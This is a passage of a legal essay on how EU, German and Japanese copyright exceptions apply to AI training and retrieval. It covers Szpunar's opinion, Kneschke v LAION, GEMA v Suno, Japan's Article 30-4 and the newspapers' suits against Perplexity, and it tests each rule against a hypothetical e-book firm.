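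The judgment and Szpunar's opinion are mostly compatible. A developer may be free to train on a song and still be liable if the song ends up inside the model, which developers can't reliably prevent. The court noted that researchers have found no complete solution to models reproducing their training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* suggests treating such reproduction as incidental inclusion, a separate exception for material that gets into a work by accident. That is plausible for a stray paragraph that someone extracts with effort, but less so for well-known songs that a chatbot roughly reproduces on request.

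### Retrieval

Szpunar's advice on retrieval is the part the Court needs, and it depends much less on the purpose of the use. A chatbot that fetches a news article to answer a question makes an online use of the article. The provider can infringe the publisher's right by accessing the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall or a technical block on scraping. It can also infringe that right by giving an answer that recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use, and leaving an article open to readers doesn't imply consent to its use by chatbots.

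The example that Like Company gave probably fails this test. The company had published an article about a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. Rijo reports that Szpunar didn't think the summary appeared to infringe.

Szpunar believes that publishers who can block scraping are in a strong bargaining position. Schrepel disagrees because, on the opinion's own facts, Google's bots collect pages for both search and the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. That looks like a serious weakness in Szpunar's argument. However, the approach is promising for dealing with false labels, because a firm that builds a retrieval system over its copied e-books would gain nothing from calling it training if courts ask whether the answers replace the books.

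### Choosing where to train

Developers can also avoid Article 4 by copying works outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so whether copying infringes normally depends on the law of the country where it takes place. A developer who trains in the United States would ordinarily need to rely on fair use.

In a second Munich case, LG München I (2026) ruled in July 2026 for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose music generator had more than ten million users by May 2024. Suno had trained in the United States on millions of complete recordings. It extracted the songs in dispute from YouTube by getting round the "rolling cipher", a technical measure that hides the address of the underlying file. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, style and title of six songs, in one case 176 times, and obtained recordings that GEMA said reproduced the music.

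The court prohibited Suno from copying the songs in the United States for training, from storing them in a model in Germany, and from offering them to the German public through its service. The German court therefore ruled on training copies made abroad, although EU conflict rules would normally require it to apply American law to them. Storage on German servers counts as an act in Germany wherever the training took place. Article 4 would have been a poor defence for the original copies even if Suno had made them in Munich, since on Szpunar's reading copying that circumvents technical protection isn't based on lawful access.

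The AI Act addresses the problem through access to the European market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. A recital states that this applies to any provider who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the training copies were made, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, which Szpunar sees as a way for owners to check whether developers respected their opt-outs.

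The duty may not extend to copying outside the EU. A recital can help a court interpret a rule but can't create one. The rule itself requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a provider can argue that this law doesn't apply to copying in Texas. But the reference to opt-outs would achieve little if providers could avoid it by renting a foreign server. Even if the duty does extend that far, the Commission can fine a provider under the AI Act for failing to keep a proper policy, but that failure doesn't turn lawful copying in Texas into an infringement for which an author can sue.

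None of this would affect the e-book firm, because its genre classifier isn't a general-purpose model and the firm doesn't plan to put it on the market. Moving the training abroad wouldn't help the firm much, because its employees open the books in Europe and make new copies there.

### The e-books under Article 4

In variant A, the firm meets the first two conditions because it has lawful access to the million e-books through purchase or subscription and its classifier counts as text mining.

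The Directive makes contract terms unenforceable when they conflict with Article 3 but not when they conflict with Article 4, so the publishers can still sue over the term of sale that forbids a shared library. If the terms also reserve text mining, Article 4 doesn't apply, because a contract term can serve as the opt-out for works that aren't publicly available online, such as these e-books. A ban on shared libraries alone may not be enough, because the reservation must be express and the ban doesn't mention mining. Publishers can fix this by adding a sentence to their terms that reserves text mining.

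If they haven't, the firm has an arguable case for its first set of copies, provided it planned the training when it made them. Its case is poor for keeping the books after training and for the copies employees make when they read. The three-step test also weighs against the firm, much more clearly than in any dispute over language models. Selling e-books to readers is the normal way of exploiting them, and the library directly replaces those sales. Someone who agrees with everything Szpunar wrote about training could still reject the library on this ground.

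In the earlier calculation, a firm choosing between copying and buying a licence needed a better than 34% chance of success to choose copying, and Article 4 probably doesn't give it that chance if it keeps a permanent library. A firm that had already made the copies needed only about a 1 in 150 chance. The law on mixed purposes and retention is unsettled enough that such a firm may well have that chance, so it would still train its model and plead the exception.

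Variant B is easier to decide because the firm took its books from a shadow library and so had no lawful access. A court following Szpunar's reading wouldn't need to consider what the copies were for. The firm can't fix this by training a better model or by deleting the books promptly. If its lawyers put the chance of success below one in 150, it would save money by not training the model.

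## When may a research body copy works that companies later use?

Article 3 of the Copyright Directive lets research organisations copy works for text mining even if the owners have opted out. A company can't rely on this exemption directly, but it can fund an organisation that does, or wait for one to publish something useful. The benefit to companies depends on how close their ties to the researchers may be and on what the researchers may pass on.

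### What Article 3 allows

A qualifying body with lawful access to works may copy them to mine them "for the purposes of scientific research". The exception applies to copyright, the press publishers' right and the EU database right. *Development of Large Language Models* (2025), an article on what the rule means for research institutions and libraries, explains that contracts can't override it and that member states can't make researchers pay for using it. A university whose journal subscription forbids mining may therefore mine the journals anyway. Publishers can still protect their servers, for instance by checking IP addresses, as long as the measures go no further than security requires. They can also charge more to subscribers who are likely to mine, and a university would probably find it slow and expensive to challenge the price in court.

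Researchers may keep their copies for as long as they need them for research, including checking results. *Development of Large Language Models* suggests that a university could perhaps keep its training texts for as long as the trained model is openly available. Retention would cause a research body little trouble, although it was one of the weakest parts of the e-book firm's case under Article 4.

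The European Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. As Rosati (2025) recounts in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for "Research" and "Learning"*, legislators added Article 4 during the negotiations and gave it an opt-out so that it wouldn't damage licensing. Under Article 3, owners must rely on lawful access, the three-step test, and the conditions on who may copy and why.

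Article 3's purpose condition is loose. Like Article 4, it doesn't use the word "sole", so its wording doesn't exclude a university that copies works for research and also hopes to develop a product. The Directive doesn't define scientific research, and the Commission's proposed definition is for data-protection law. Rosati thinks the term covers any activity that seeks new knowledge by scientific methods, whether or not it is commercial. Most commercial research still falls outside Article 3 because the bodies doing it don't qualify.

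### Who counts as a research organisation

A research organisation can be a university, an institute, a hospital or any other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it can get preferential access to its results.

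The rule on preferential access is the Directive's main defence against a company that sets up a research body as a front. It applies only when the same company both controls the body and gets preferential access to its results. A company may therefore control an institute that publishes everything to everyone at once, or buy early access to the results of an institute it doesn't control. Allowing paid early access looks like a gap, since a customer that sees results three months early can profit from them without a seat on the board.

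How strict the rule is depends on whether an organisation is disqualified only when a company actually gets preferential access. One of the Directive's recitals describes companies whose position, for example as a shareholder or member, "could result" in such access. Rosati therefore thinks the mere possibility disqualifies the organisation. *Development of Large Language Models* similarly advises private universities to write guarantees against preferential access into their statutes.

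Cultural heritage institutions, which include public libraries, museums and archives, can also use Article 3. The Directive doesn't apply the conditions on profits and corporate influence to them, so a company-funded archive might be easier to defend than a company-funded institute. Its copying would still have to be for scientific research. The e-book firm can't qualify just by calling its collection a library, because the Directive requires a library to be open to the public.

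Germany implemented Article 3 in section 60d of its copyright act, with some differences. Section 60d also covers individual researchers with non-commercial purposes, whom the Directive leaves out. It lets non-commercial users share copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individual reviewers who check the quality of the work. They must end this access when the research or review is over.

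The most important difference for gaming between the Directive and section 60d is in the rule on corporate influence. The Directive makes the absence of preferential access part of the definition of a research organisation. Section 60d defines the organisation, then uses a separate sentence to exclude any that cooperates with a private company that has both decisive influence and preferential access. This structure affects who has to prove what. A defendant normally has to show that it meets the conditions of an exception, but in Germany's first case on section 60d and AI datasets, the court inferred from the separate sentence that the copyright owner must prove the exclusion. The owner then has to find out about the private dealings between a research body and its funders.

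### Kneschke v LAION

That case, which concerns a single photograph, is now before Germany's highest civil court. LAION, a German non-profit association founded in July 2021, publishes datasets for training AI models. Later that year it began building LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. It started from an American collection of image web addresses and short descriptions. LAION downloaded the images and used software to remove pairs whose description matched the image poorly. For the rest, it recorded the web address, the description and some other data.

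The published dataset therefore contains links and text but no images. LAION copied far more images than the dataset lists, because it also downloaded the ones it rejected. The two sides disagree about whether it deleted the files afterwards. LAION says its software deleted them automatically and immediately.

One of the files was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, on the website of a stock photo agency. The agency's terms barred automated programs from visiting the site or downloading its content. Kneschke asked a court for an injunction to stop LAION from copying the photograph to make training datasets.

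The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024). It found that section 60d applied, so it didn't have to decide whether Germany's version of Article 4 also covered the download. The court doubted that it did, because it was inclined to accept the agency's terms as a valid opt-out.

The court defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. A step such as collecting data can count if it is meant to lead to knowledge later, since many empirical studies begin that way. LAION's dataset qualified because LAION had published it free of charge, which made it available to people who study neural networks. The court didn't need to decide whether LAION also trained its own models. It also considered it irrelevant that companies might use the dataset, because corporate research is still research, even though companies can't claim the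 exception.

The court also found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION published the dataset for free and wasn't developing a paid product from it. Under a recital in the 2001 Information Society Directive, courts should judge this by the activity, not by how the organisation is structured or funded.

The test is fairly easy to pass. LAION proved both a research purpose and a non-commercial one by posting a file for anyone to download, and if everyone gets the file at the same time, nobody has preferential access. This condition is a serious drawback for a company that wants exclusive data, because its competitors get the data too, but a company whose main advantage is its computing power may not mind. Few university groups can afford to train an image generator on billions of pictures, so the companies that can will often gain the most from an open dataset.

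Kneschke also argued that companies controlled LAION, but the evidence of influence and the evidence of preferential access pointed to different companies. One company employed a LAION co-founder as its head of machine learning operations and another LAION member as a research scientist, but Kneschke didn't allege that it got the dataset before anyone else. The evidence of preferential access was a September 2021 chat in which a co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because LAION had received 5,000 dollars from someone who, according to Kneschke, worked for a commercial AI provider. The co-founder wanted that person to have the data even if LAION couldn't release it to the public yet.

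LG Hamburg left open whether a promise of early access could be enough, and noted that Kneschke hadn't claimed that anyone received the data early. The promise made no difference because nothing showed that the paying company had decisive influence over LAION. The ruling follows the German wording closely and confirms the gap for customers who pay for early access but don't control the organisation. Under the Directive's wording, LAION might have had to prove its independence, though it isn't clear that it would have failed.

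### The appeal court's reasons

The Hamburg appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the court found that Germany's versions of both Article 3 (the research exception) and Article 4 (the general exception) covered the download. The research exception alone would have been enough. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* suggests that the court added the general exception to make the judgment harder to overturn.

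The appeal court held that making the dataset was a methodical and verifiable process aimed at later knowledge, and classed it as applied research. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* adds that the judges relied on LAION's new filtering methods, which used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The filtering is a better reason to call the work research than free publication is, because it concerns what LAION did rather than what others might do with the dataset. By April 2024, other academic works had also cited LAION's paper on the dataset 1,403 times. A body that downloaded files with standard tools and reported nothing about its methods would have a much weaker claim.

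Freshfields reports that the court also regarded the later use of the dataset for AI training as scientific research. If other courts took this literally, nearly all model development would count as research, and only the conditions on who may copy would limit Article 3. But the court didn't need to classify later uses to decide LAION's case, which was about a download LAION made to compare a picture with its description.

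Later commercial use didn't change the outcome. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the Federal Court of Justice's announcement of the next appeal, summarises the reasoning that under an open-source approach, the results are available to everyone, including commercial providers. Bird & Bird reports that donations and other outside funding didn't automatically make LAION commercial either.

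LAION admitted that a company had given it computing power when it was starting up, but said that another institution had done the same and that the company had paid it no money. The appeal court held that neither donated computing power nor a payment of 5,000 dollars for access to data amounts to structural control over what an organisation researches. The judges also saw no conflict in LAION having members who worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, unless those members controlled LAION as representatives of their employers.

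The payment is the easiest of these to dismiss, since 5,000 dollars buys very little influence over a project of this size. Computing power is harder to dismiss, because an association that can't build its datasets without one donor's machines has a strong reason to build what the donor wants, even without being told to. LAION was less dependent because it had a second supplier, and the Directive's examples of decisive influence are shareholders and members, so the court had some basis for looking at formal control. But a firm that wants a research body to do its copying could conclude from the judgment that it should donate computing power and avoid taking a board seat.

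The judges' view of the staff seems sensible. LAION pointed out that its members are volunteers who have to earn a living elsewhere, and many people who know how to build such datasets work for technology companies. A rule that disqualified their employers' competitors, or any association that included them, would exclude a lot of ordinary research. Still, an employee can know what the company would like to have without formally representing it. It would help to know whether the employer paid for time spent on the project or assigned the work.

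The court also applied the three-step test. It found that a dataset for internal analysis doesn't compete with the sale of photographs, and that the possible effect of future AI models on Kneschke's income was too abstract. According to Bird & Bird, the court didn't think the copying harmed Kneschke unreasonably, partly because the law gives owners an opt-out and Kneschke hadn't declared a valid one. The opt-out argument works only for Article 4, because Article 3, the research exception, has no opt-out. A court that relied only on Article 3 would need to justify the third step another way, probably by the public benefit of research. Kneschke gets no payment because the legislature decided to exempt such uses from remuneration, according to the judgment as quoted in heise's *AI Training*.

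### The Federal Court of Justice

The appeal court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions are so important, and the Federal Court of Justice heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was legally a copy, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook case of mining because it produced information about whether the picture and text matched.

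Kneschke's argument on this point is weak. The German definition expressly covers analyzing "one or more" works, and LAION repeated its comparison billions of times. If the argument succeeded, LAION could not rely on the research exception either, because both exceptions permit only mining.

Koch also explained that the court has to send open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to do this and that the questions could include the research exception. The Federal Court doesn't appear to have referred any questions by early December.

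Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision, but no statement from the court seems to confirm it. The court could decide that day to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, and it would then wait for the answers before ruling on Kneschke's claim.

A referral would be useful because the Advocate General's opinion in the Like Company case concerns Article 4 and press publishers, and doesn't settle how much influence a company may have over a research body or whether collecting data is research. The European Commission is also considering whether to revise the copyright rules, so the judges could issue a definition at about the same time as the Commission proposes changing it.

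### Whether companies can over-use Article 3

Rosati warns that commercial developers might turn to Article 3 to avoid the limits of Article 4, especially the opt-out. The Directive encourages research bodies to work with companies, and courts may interpret "research organisation" and "scientific research" broadly. A developer that can't lawfully copy a publisher's books under Article 4 might then find a university that can copy them under Article 3.

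Rosati thinks the Hamburg Regional Court made this easier. In Rosati's view, scraping the web isn't scientific research, and making a dataset may not be either, because neither produces new knowledge in itself and indiscriminate collection isn't a scientific method. Rosati also doubts that LAION qualifies as a research organisation, since no public authority has formally recognised it as one. Rosati criticises the court for attaching no importance to LAION members' jobs at a commercial partner.

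The objection about recognition is the weakest of these, because the Directive requires state recognition only for the public-interest route, and a body that works on a not-for-profit basis can qualify without it. The objection about scraping is stronger, but it goes too far if it excludes every preparatory step. Astronomers, for example, spend years collecting images before anyone learns anything from them. Collection should qualify if it is done in a way that answers a research question, and the appeal court partly addressed this by considering LAION's filtering methods.

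Rosati is most persuasive on the limits of partnerships. Article 3 lets a research body use a company's tools, but the body must carry out the mining itself. If the company trains a model on the collection, it is a different user making different copies, and Article 3 doesn't protect it. The exception lets researchers copy works but not transfer the copies to anyone else.

*Development of Large Language Models* argues for letting companies benefit. Publicly funded institutions are meant to share their results with society, and EU research policy counts businesses as part of society. National libraries, for instance, can build language models for smaller languages that commercial developers find unprofitable. A model trained in a national law library could help courts and ministries, and law firms would want it too. If the exception applied only to research that no company ever used, much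 of the public benefit would disappear.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about copies and the other is mostly about results. *Development of Large Language Models* agrees that Article 3 doesn't let a university license its training texts to companies, and doubts that the university may sell them even to other research organisations. It says that nobody may use texts copied under Article 3 for commercial training unless the owners have had a chance to opt out. It would allow an open release of the trained model, including for commercial use, as long as the model doesn't contain copies of the works.

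LAION-5B fits this distinction quite well. A company that takes the dataset receives links, so it has to download the pictures itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. In the EU this would usually be Article 4, which lets rights holders opt out. The company saves the cost of finding and filtering the images, but the owners' rights still apply. Critics call such arrangements "data laundering", a complaint that would fit much better if LAION had distributed the pictures.

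The distinction works less well for finished models. Suppose a university trains a language model on a million novels whose publishers have all opted out, then releases it to everyone. A company can put the model into a paid product without copying the novels, so it doesn't need to rely on Article 4. The publishers' opt-outs therefore don't stop the company from profiting from their books. This can happen even if the university did nothing improper and had no contact with the company.

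Publishers would still have a claim if the model had memorised their books, as the Munich court found OpenAI's models had done with song lyrics. But they would have to show this for particular books. For books the model hasn't memorised, their best remaining argument is probably the three-step test, which they would have to apply to the university's training.

### SHARE and its licence

Researchers can limit commercial use themselves when they release a model. In *SHARE*, Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026), of Erasmus University Rotterdam and the Open University, describe an attempt to do so. They trained two language models for the social sciences and humanities, with about 4 billion and 14 billion weights. The training texts came from Wikipedia, the free book collection Project Gutenberg and academic publications, most of them open access. The team relied on the EU's research exception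 because it couldn't have asked every author for permission.

Authors and publishers told the team that they resented commercial AI companies for exploiting academic work. The team had considered a permissive licence, which would have suited the principles of open science, but decided it would invite more exploitation. The licence it chose forbids commercial use of the models. It also forbids distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. Without the ban on distillation, a company could have trained its own model on a SHARE model's output and sold it.

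The team also built an interface that highlights the words in a user's draft that the model rates as unlikely, but generates no text. This gives scholars something to think about and makes it harder to use the model to write a student's essay. Companies can't easily turn the interface into a rival source of articles, though the underlying model can still generate text.

The licence deals with the problem of finished models better than Article 3 does, but it works only if people obey it. The team chose it for ethical reasons, and the Directive doesn't require it. If a company ignored the ban, the universities could complain, but an author whose paper was in the training data might have no right to enforce the licence. The audits of AI supply chains also suggest that such terms often disappear as other developers build on a model.

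Banning commercial use also has a downside for the public. Under the same licence, neither a small law firm nor a commercial fact-checker could use the law library's model. Such bans are reasonable for academic papers whose authors object to commercial use, but they are harder to defend for a national language model that the public paid for because no company would build one.

SHARE also received computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, through an academic grant, and from Dutch public bodies. Gonçalves and colleagues report that all support was unconditional and that the funders had no say in the study. This looks like the support that the Hamburg appeal court accepted for LAION, except that NVIDIA can't use the resulting models commercially either.

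Part of the training took place on American servers. The team processed the raw texts in the EU, sent them to the United States as tokens (the numbered pieces of text that a language model works with), and deleted them 30 days after training. Tokens are effectively still copies, because anyone with the right software can turn them back into text. Since copyright is territorial, the team may need to justify those copies under American law, even if it fully complied with Article 3 in Europe.

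Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether the models could reproduce their training texts. The models failed to continue excerpts accurately, except for disclaimers and standard headers. This supports the view that the models contain few copies of the texts, and that copyright therefore doesn't restrict people from downloading them. But the larger model had completed only 15% of its training, and models tend to memorise more when texts are repeated in training.

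### The e-books under Article 3

In variant C, the e-book firm funds a non-profit body that collects the million books. The arrangement must meet several conditions, and each one reduces the firm's chances.

The non-profit must have research as its primary goal. If it exists only to supply the firm, it doesn't qualify, even if its statutes list research as its purpose. It probably qualifies if it has researchers who study the books and publish their findings, and under the Hamburg rulings the firm's funding alone wouldn't disqualify it. It also needs lawful access to the books, so it can buy or subscribe to them but can't use a shadow library. Once it has lawful access, it can ignore any contract term that forbids mining.

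The non-profit isn't a research organisation if the firm appoints its board and receives the collection before anyone else. In Germany the publishers would have to prove both facts. They might get hold of a funding agreement or a careless chat message, as Kneschke did, but a firm that has read the LAION judgments would try to avoid formal control. The non-profit would find it much harder to qualify if a court followed Rosati and treated possible preferential access as enough to disqualify it.

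Even a fully independent non-profit can't supply the firm with books for its staff to read. Article 3 lets the non-profit copy the books for mining and keep them for research, but not send them to the firm. When the firm saves the books on its own servers, it makes new copies that Article 3 doesn't cover. Article 4 doesn't help either, because the staff want to read the books, not mine them. Giving employees honorary posts at the non-profit wouldn't change this. Article 3 covers people attached to a research organisation, but an employee who opens a novel on a tablet to read it still isn't mining it.

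The publishers can therefore win without establishing the non-profit's real purpose. They need to prove the transfer, which depends on evidence about files and servers. This makes variant C unlikely to save a firm money. If a convincing research programme costs 2 million, then on the earlier figures a firm that can still buy a licence needs a 47% chance of success before the arrangement is cheaper than licensing. A firm that receives a million complete books is unlikely to have a chance close to 47%.

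The firm would do better if it wanted an AI model. It could fund an independent university to train one on the books, including those whose publishers had opted out, and use the model once the university released it to everyone. If the model contained no copies of the books, the firm would have a good chance of paying the publishers nothing, though its staff still couldn't read the books.

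## How does Japanese law treat copying with mixed purposes?

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act treats universities and companies alike, whether or not their work is commercial, so a Japanese firm would gain nothing by paying a research body to do its copying. The exemption depends on whether the copier wants anyone to enjoy what the works express. If a firm copies books for its staff to read, also using them to train a model probably wouldn't make the copying exempt.

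### What Article 30-4 permits

Japan's *Copyright Act* (1970), in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, lets anyone exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if their purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to cause another person to enjoy them. It gives three examples: testing recording technology and the like; data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements such as language, sounds or images from a large number of works; and computer processing in which nobody perceives what the work expresses. The permission doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use.

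Japan adopted its first exception for data analysis in 2009, before any other country. The current provision took effect in 2019. In *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, Tatsuhiro Ueno calls the country a "Paradise for Machine learning" because the law doesn't restrict who may analyse works or why, gives copyright owners no opt-out, and doesn't require lawful access.

The words "in any way" also affect who can receive the copies. *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* (Ota and Sasaki, 2025), a law firm's review of newspaper lawsuits against an AI company, points out that the article covers passing copies to other people for analysis, which the EU and British exceptions don't. A Japanese university could collect a million novels and send the files to a company that wants to train on them. But the company could also copy the novels itself, so it has no reason to have the university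 do it.

Legislators justified this breadth by pointing to how authors earn money. Readers and viewers pay to enjoy a work, so someone who copies a painting only to test a printer hasn't deprived the painter of a customer.

### When a second purpose defeats the exemption

The General Understanding on AI and Copyright (*AI と著作権に関する考え方について*, 2024) is the most detailed official interpretation of Article 30-4. A legal subcommittee of the Cultural Council (文化審議会), an expert body under Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, wrote it after seven months of meetings and nearly 25,000 public comments.

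The subcommittee takes "enjoyment" to mean satisfying a viewer's intellectual or mental desires through the work. An employee who reads a dull textbook to learn accounting probably enjoys it in this sense. But looking at a work isn't always enjoyment. Engineers who copy artworks to test a camera or printer presumably look at the results, but the Cultural Council still counts this as non-enjoyment. Staff who open a few novels to check for damaged files should be safe for the same reason.

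The subcommittee considers Article 30-4 inapplicable if even one purpose of the copying is enjoyment, even when the main purpose is something else. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* reports that most academics and practitioners agree. This interpretation is much stricter than the EU's general exception, whose wording leaves room for a firm to copy partly for mining and partly for reading.

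The rule works well against nominal uses because a court doesn't need to decide whether the training was serious. The court can accept everything the firm says about its model and still reject the exemption because the staff were going to read the books. But developers who have a real training programme and also let employees read the collection lose the exemption too, at least for copies that serve both purposes. They would have to keep a separate licensed collection for reading.

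An aim of enjoyment rules out the exemption only if the enjoyment is of the works that the developer copies. Someone who trains an image generator and hopes to enjoy its pictures isn't disqualified, unless they aim to reproduce expression from the training images. Without this limit, the exemption would exclude almost every model that people use for entertainment.

Under a minority view, any copying for data analysis qualifies. Ueno attributes this view to Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe, who rely on Article 30-4 listing data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment. The article's English wording gives them some support, since it permits copying in the listed cases "or in any other case" without a purpose of enjoyment, as though each listed case were enough by itself.

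Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable because of Article 47-5, which lets people analyse works by computer and show users small parts of them along with the results. If Article 30-4 already covered all data analysis, including analysis meant to show people the works, there would have been little need for the limits in Article 47-5. The subcommittee's reading seems the better one, and it also fits the reason for the exemption, because analysing a novel doesn't make up for the sale its author loses when somebody reads the copy.

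### Training meant to reproduce particular works

The subcommittee's clearest example of mixed purposes is deliberate overfitting, in which a developer trains a model so closely on certain works that it reproduces them. The developer is analysing data, but also wants people to see the original expression.

Copying one illustrator's drawings to fine-tune an image generator is harder to classify, because the drawings may share protected expression, such as a recurring character, as well as a style. The Cultural Council would still apply the exemption if the developer wants new pictures in the same style, since copyright doesn't protect style, but not if the developer wants pictures in which people can directly perceive the illustrator's own expression.

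A court would judge the developer's purpose from its stated intentions and from outward facts, such as how it used the works and what led up to the copying. The relevant purpose is the one the developer had when it copied, but later events can be evidence of it. An occasional output that resembles a training work proves little. Remarkably frequent outputs of this kind are one factor suggesting that the developer wanted them, unless users caused them by deliberately asking for copies. Some subcommittee members thought that effective filters against infringing outputs would suggest that the developer did not want them.

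The word "remarkably" was added because Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, objected to an earlier draft without it. Ueno warned that developers might think they would lose the exemption unless they prevented frequent matches. The objection was reasonable, since a model can memorise works that its developer never wanted it to reproduce. But developers can test how often this happens, and a company that keeps copying the same works for new training after its own tests show frequent matches has a much weaker claim that it doesn't want those matches.

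### Retrieval and Article 47-5

The same approach applies to retrieval. Article 30-4 allows a developer to convert articles into a searchable database for a chatbot if the developer doesn't aim to output their protected expression. If it aims to output even part of that expression, Article 30-4 doesn't cover the copies it makes for the database.

Article 47-5 may then apply, but its conditions are narrower. The service may show users only a minor part of the work, judged by factors such as the proportion and amount shown, and only incidentally to the search or analysis. A plagiarism checker that displays the matching sentences is a standard example. The article also lets developers make the preparatory copies such a service needs. It doesn't cover a service whose main function is to supply the works' expression, and it has its own proviso against unreasonable harm.

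This is a sensible way to handle a mixed purpose that has some public value. A plagiarism checker that couldn't show the copied sentence would be much less useful, and showing one sentence rarely replaces the book. A reading library can't use Article 47-5 because its staff see whole books.

### Databases sold for analysis

Some copying has no purpose of enjoyment but still falls under the proviso. The agreed example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The copier wants the same thing as the paying customers, so the usual argument that analysis costs the owner nothing doesn't apply.

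The Cultural Council extends the example to websites. A newspaper might publish articles for people to read and also sell the same material in a form that computers can easily analyse. A developer that scrapes the public pages to avoid paying may fall under the proviso. The proviso may also apply before the newspaper starts selling, if it blocks AI crawlers and has a record of licensing such databases, because a court could infer that it plans to sell one.

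To block AI training on its work, a Japanese publisher has to show that it has, or will probably have, a product for analysis. A statement refusing AI training isn't enough by itself, unlike a valid opt-out in the EU.

Even then, its victory may be narrow, because Ueno stresses that the proviso protects the database, not the articles in it. The database must show creativity in how its makers selected or systematically arranged the material, and the developer must have copied enough to reproduce that creative selection. A developer that scrapes a few thousand articles from a newspaper's website might not have copied enough.

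The Agency for Cultural Affairs has since overstated the protection this rule gives creators. According to Ueno, its July 2024 checklist tells creators that they can legally prevent unauthorised training if they ensure that collections containing their works are sold for AI training. Under the subcommittee's reading, the copyright in their individual works wouldn't let them do this. A novelist who followed the advice might pay to have a dataset assembled and still be unable to stop others from copying the novel for training.

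### Pirate sites

Ota and Sasaki conclude that Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act covers analysis of works downloaded from obviously illegal sites, and even of works accessed by circumventing a paywall.

Other parts of the Copyright Act support the view that Article 30-4 can cover copying from sources the user knows to be infringing. People may normally copy works for private use, but the Act, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, excludes most downloads that the user knows to be infringing. Article 47-5 doesn't allow a service to show part of a work if its provider knows that the work was made available illegally. Article 30-4 has no such condition, though legislators evidently knew how to write one. As a result, a company may be able to download a pirated novel to train a model without infringing copyright, while a person who knowingly downloads the same file to read at home may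 infringe it.

The Cultural Council tells developers to refrain strictly from collecting data from sites that they know host pirated works. In its view, knowingly using such a site doesn't automatically end the exemption, but it makes a court more likely to hold the developer responsible if its model later produces infringing output. Some members thought that it should also count towards unreasonable harm under the proviso. The leniency is partly practical, because a developer collecting billions of pages often can't tell which ones contain infringing copies, though this is a weak justification for a developer who goes directly to a shadow library.

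### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Three Japanese newspapers have sued Perplexity, an American company whose AI search service answers questions by collecting and summarising web pages. Yomiuri announced its suit in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. According to Ota and Sasaki, Yomiuri claims about 2.17 billion yen for 119,467 articles, at a basic rate of 16,500 yen each. Nikkei and Asahi followed on 26 August, claiming 2.2 billion yen each. They accuse Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and of using articles that Nikkei reserves for paying subscribers. According to The Japan Times, they also allege that Perplexity had copied and stored their content since at least June 2024.

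Perplexity disputes the claims, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026), an automatically generated summary from May. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists the Nikkei and Asahi suit as ongoing.

If the judges follow the subcommittee, they will first have to decide whether Perplexity copied the articles to give users the original expression in them. If it did, the company would have to rely on Article 47-5, and the main question would be how much of each article its answers contain. Perplexity has a better case if the answers mostly give facts in new words. The newspapers' complaint about robots.txt would help their case mainly as evidence that they sell, or plan to sell, a database for analysis.

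A ruling on these points would show how Japanese judges infer purpose from a service's output. It might reveal little about training done in name only, since nobody suggests that Perplexity's search service is a pretence. The judges could also decide some claims without interpreting the exemption, such as Nikkei and Asahi's claim that Perplexity engaged in unfair competition by attaching their names to inaccurate answers.

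Publishers and artists also want the rules changed. The Japanese newspaper publishers' association argued in June 2025 that owners should be able to opt out through tools such as robots.txt. In October 2025 the cartoonists' association published a joint statement demanding permission before training, transparency about training data, and payment. Ota and Sasaki see some reason to reconsider the law because other countries protect owners better. An opt-out would help against gaming, as it does in the EU, and a lawful-access condition would deal with the pirate sites.

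### Guidance that doesn't bind judges

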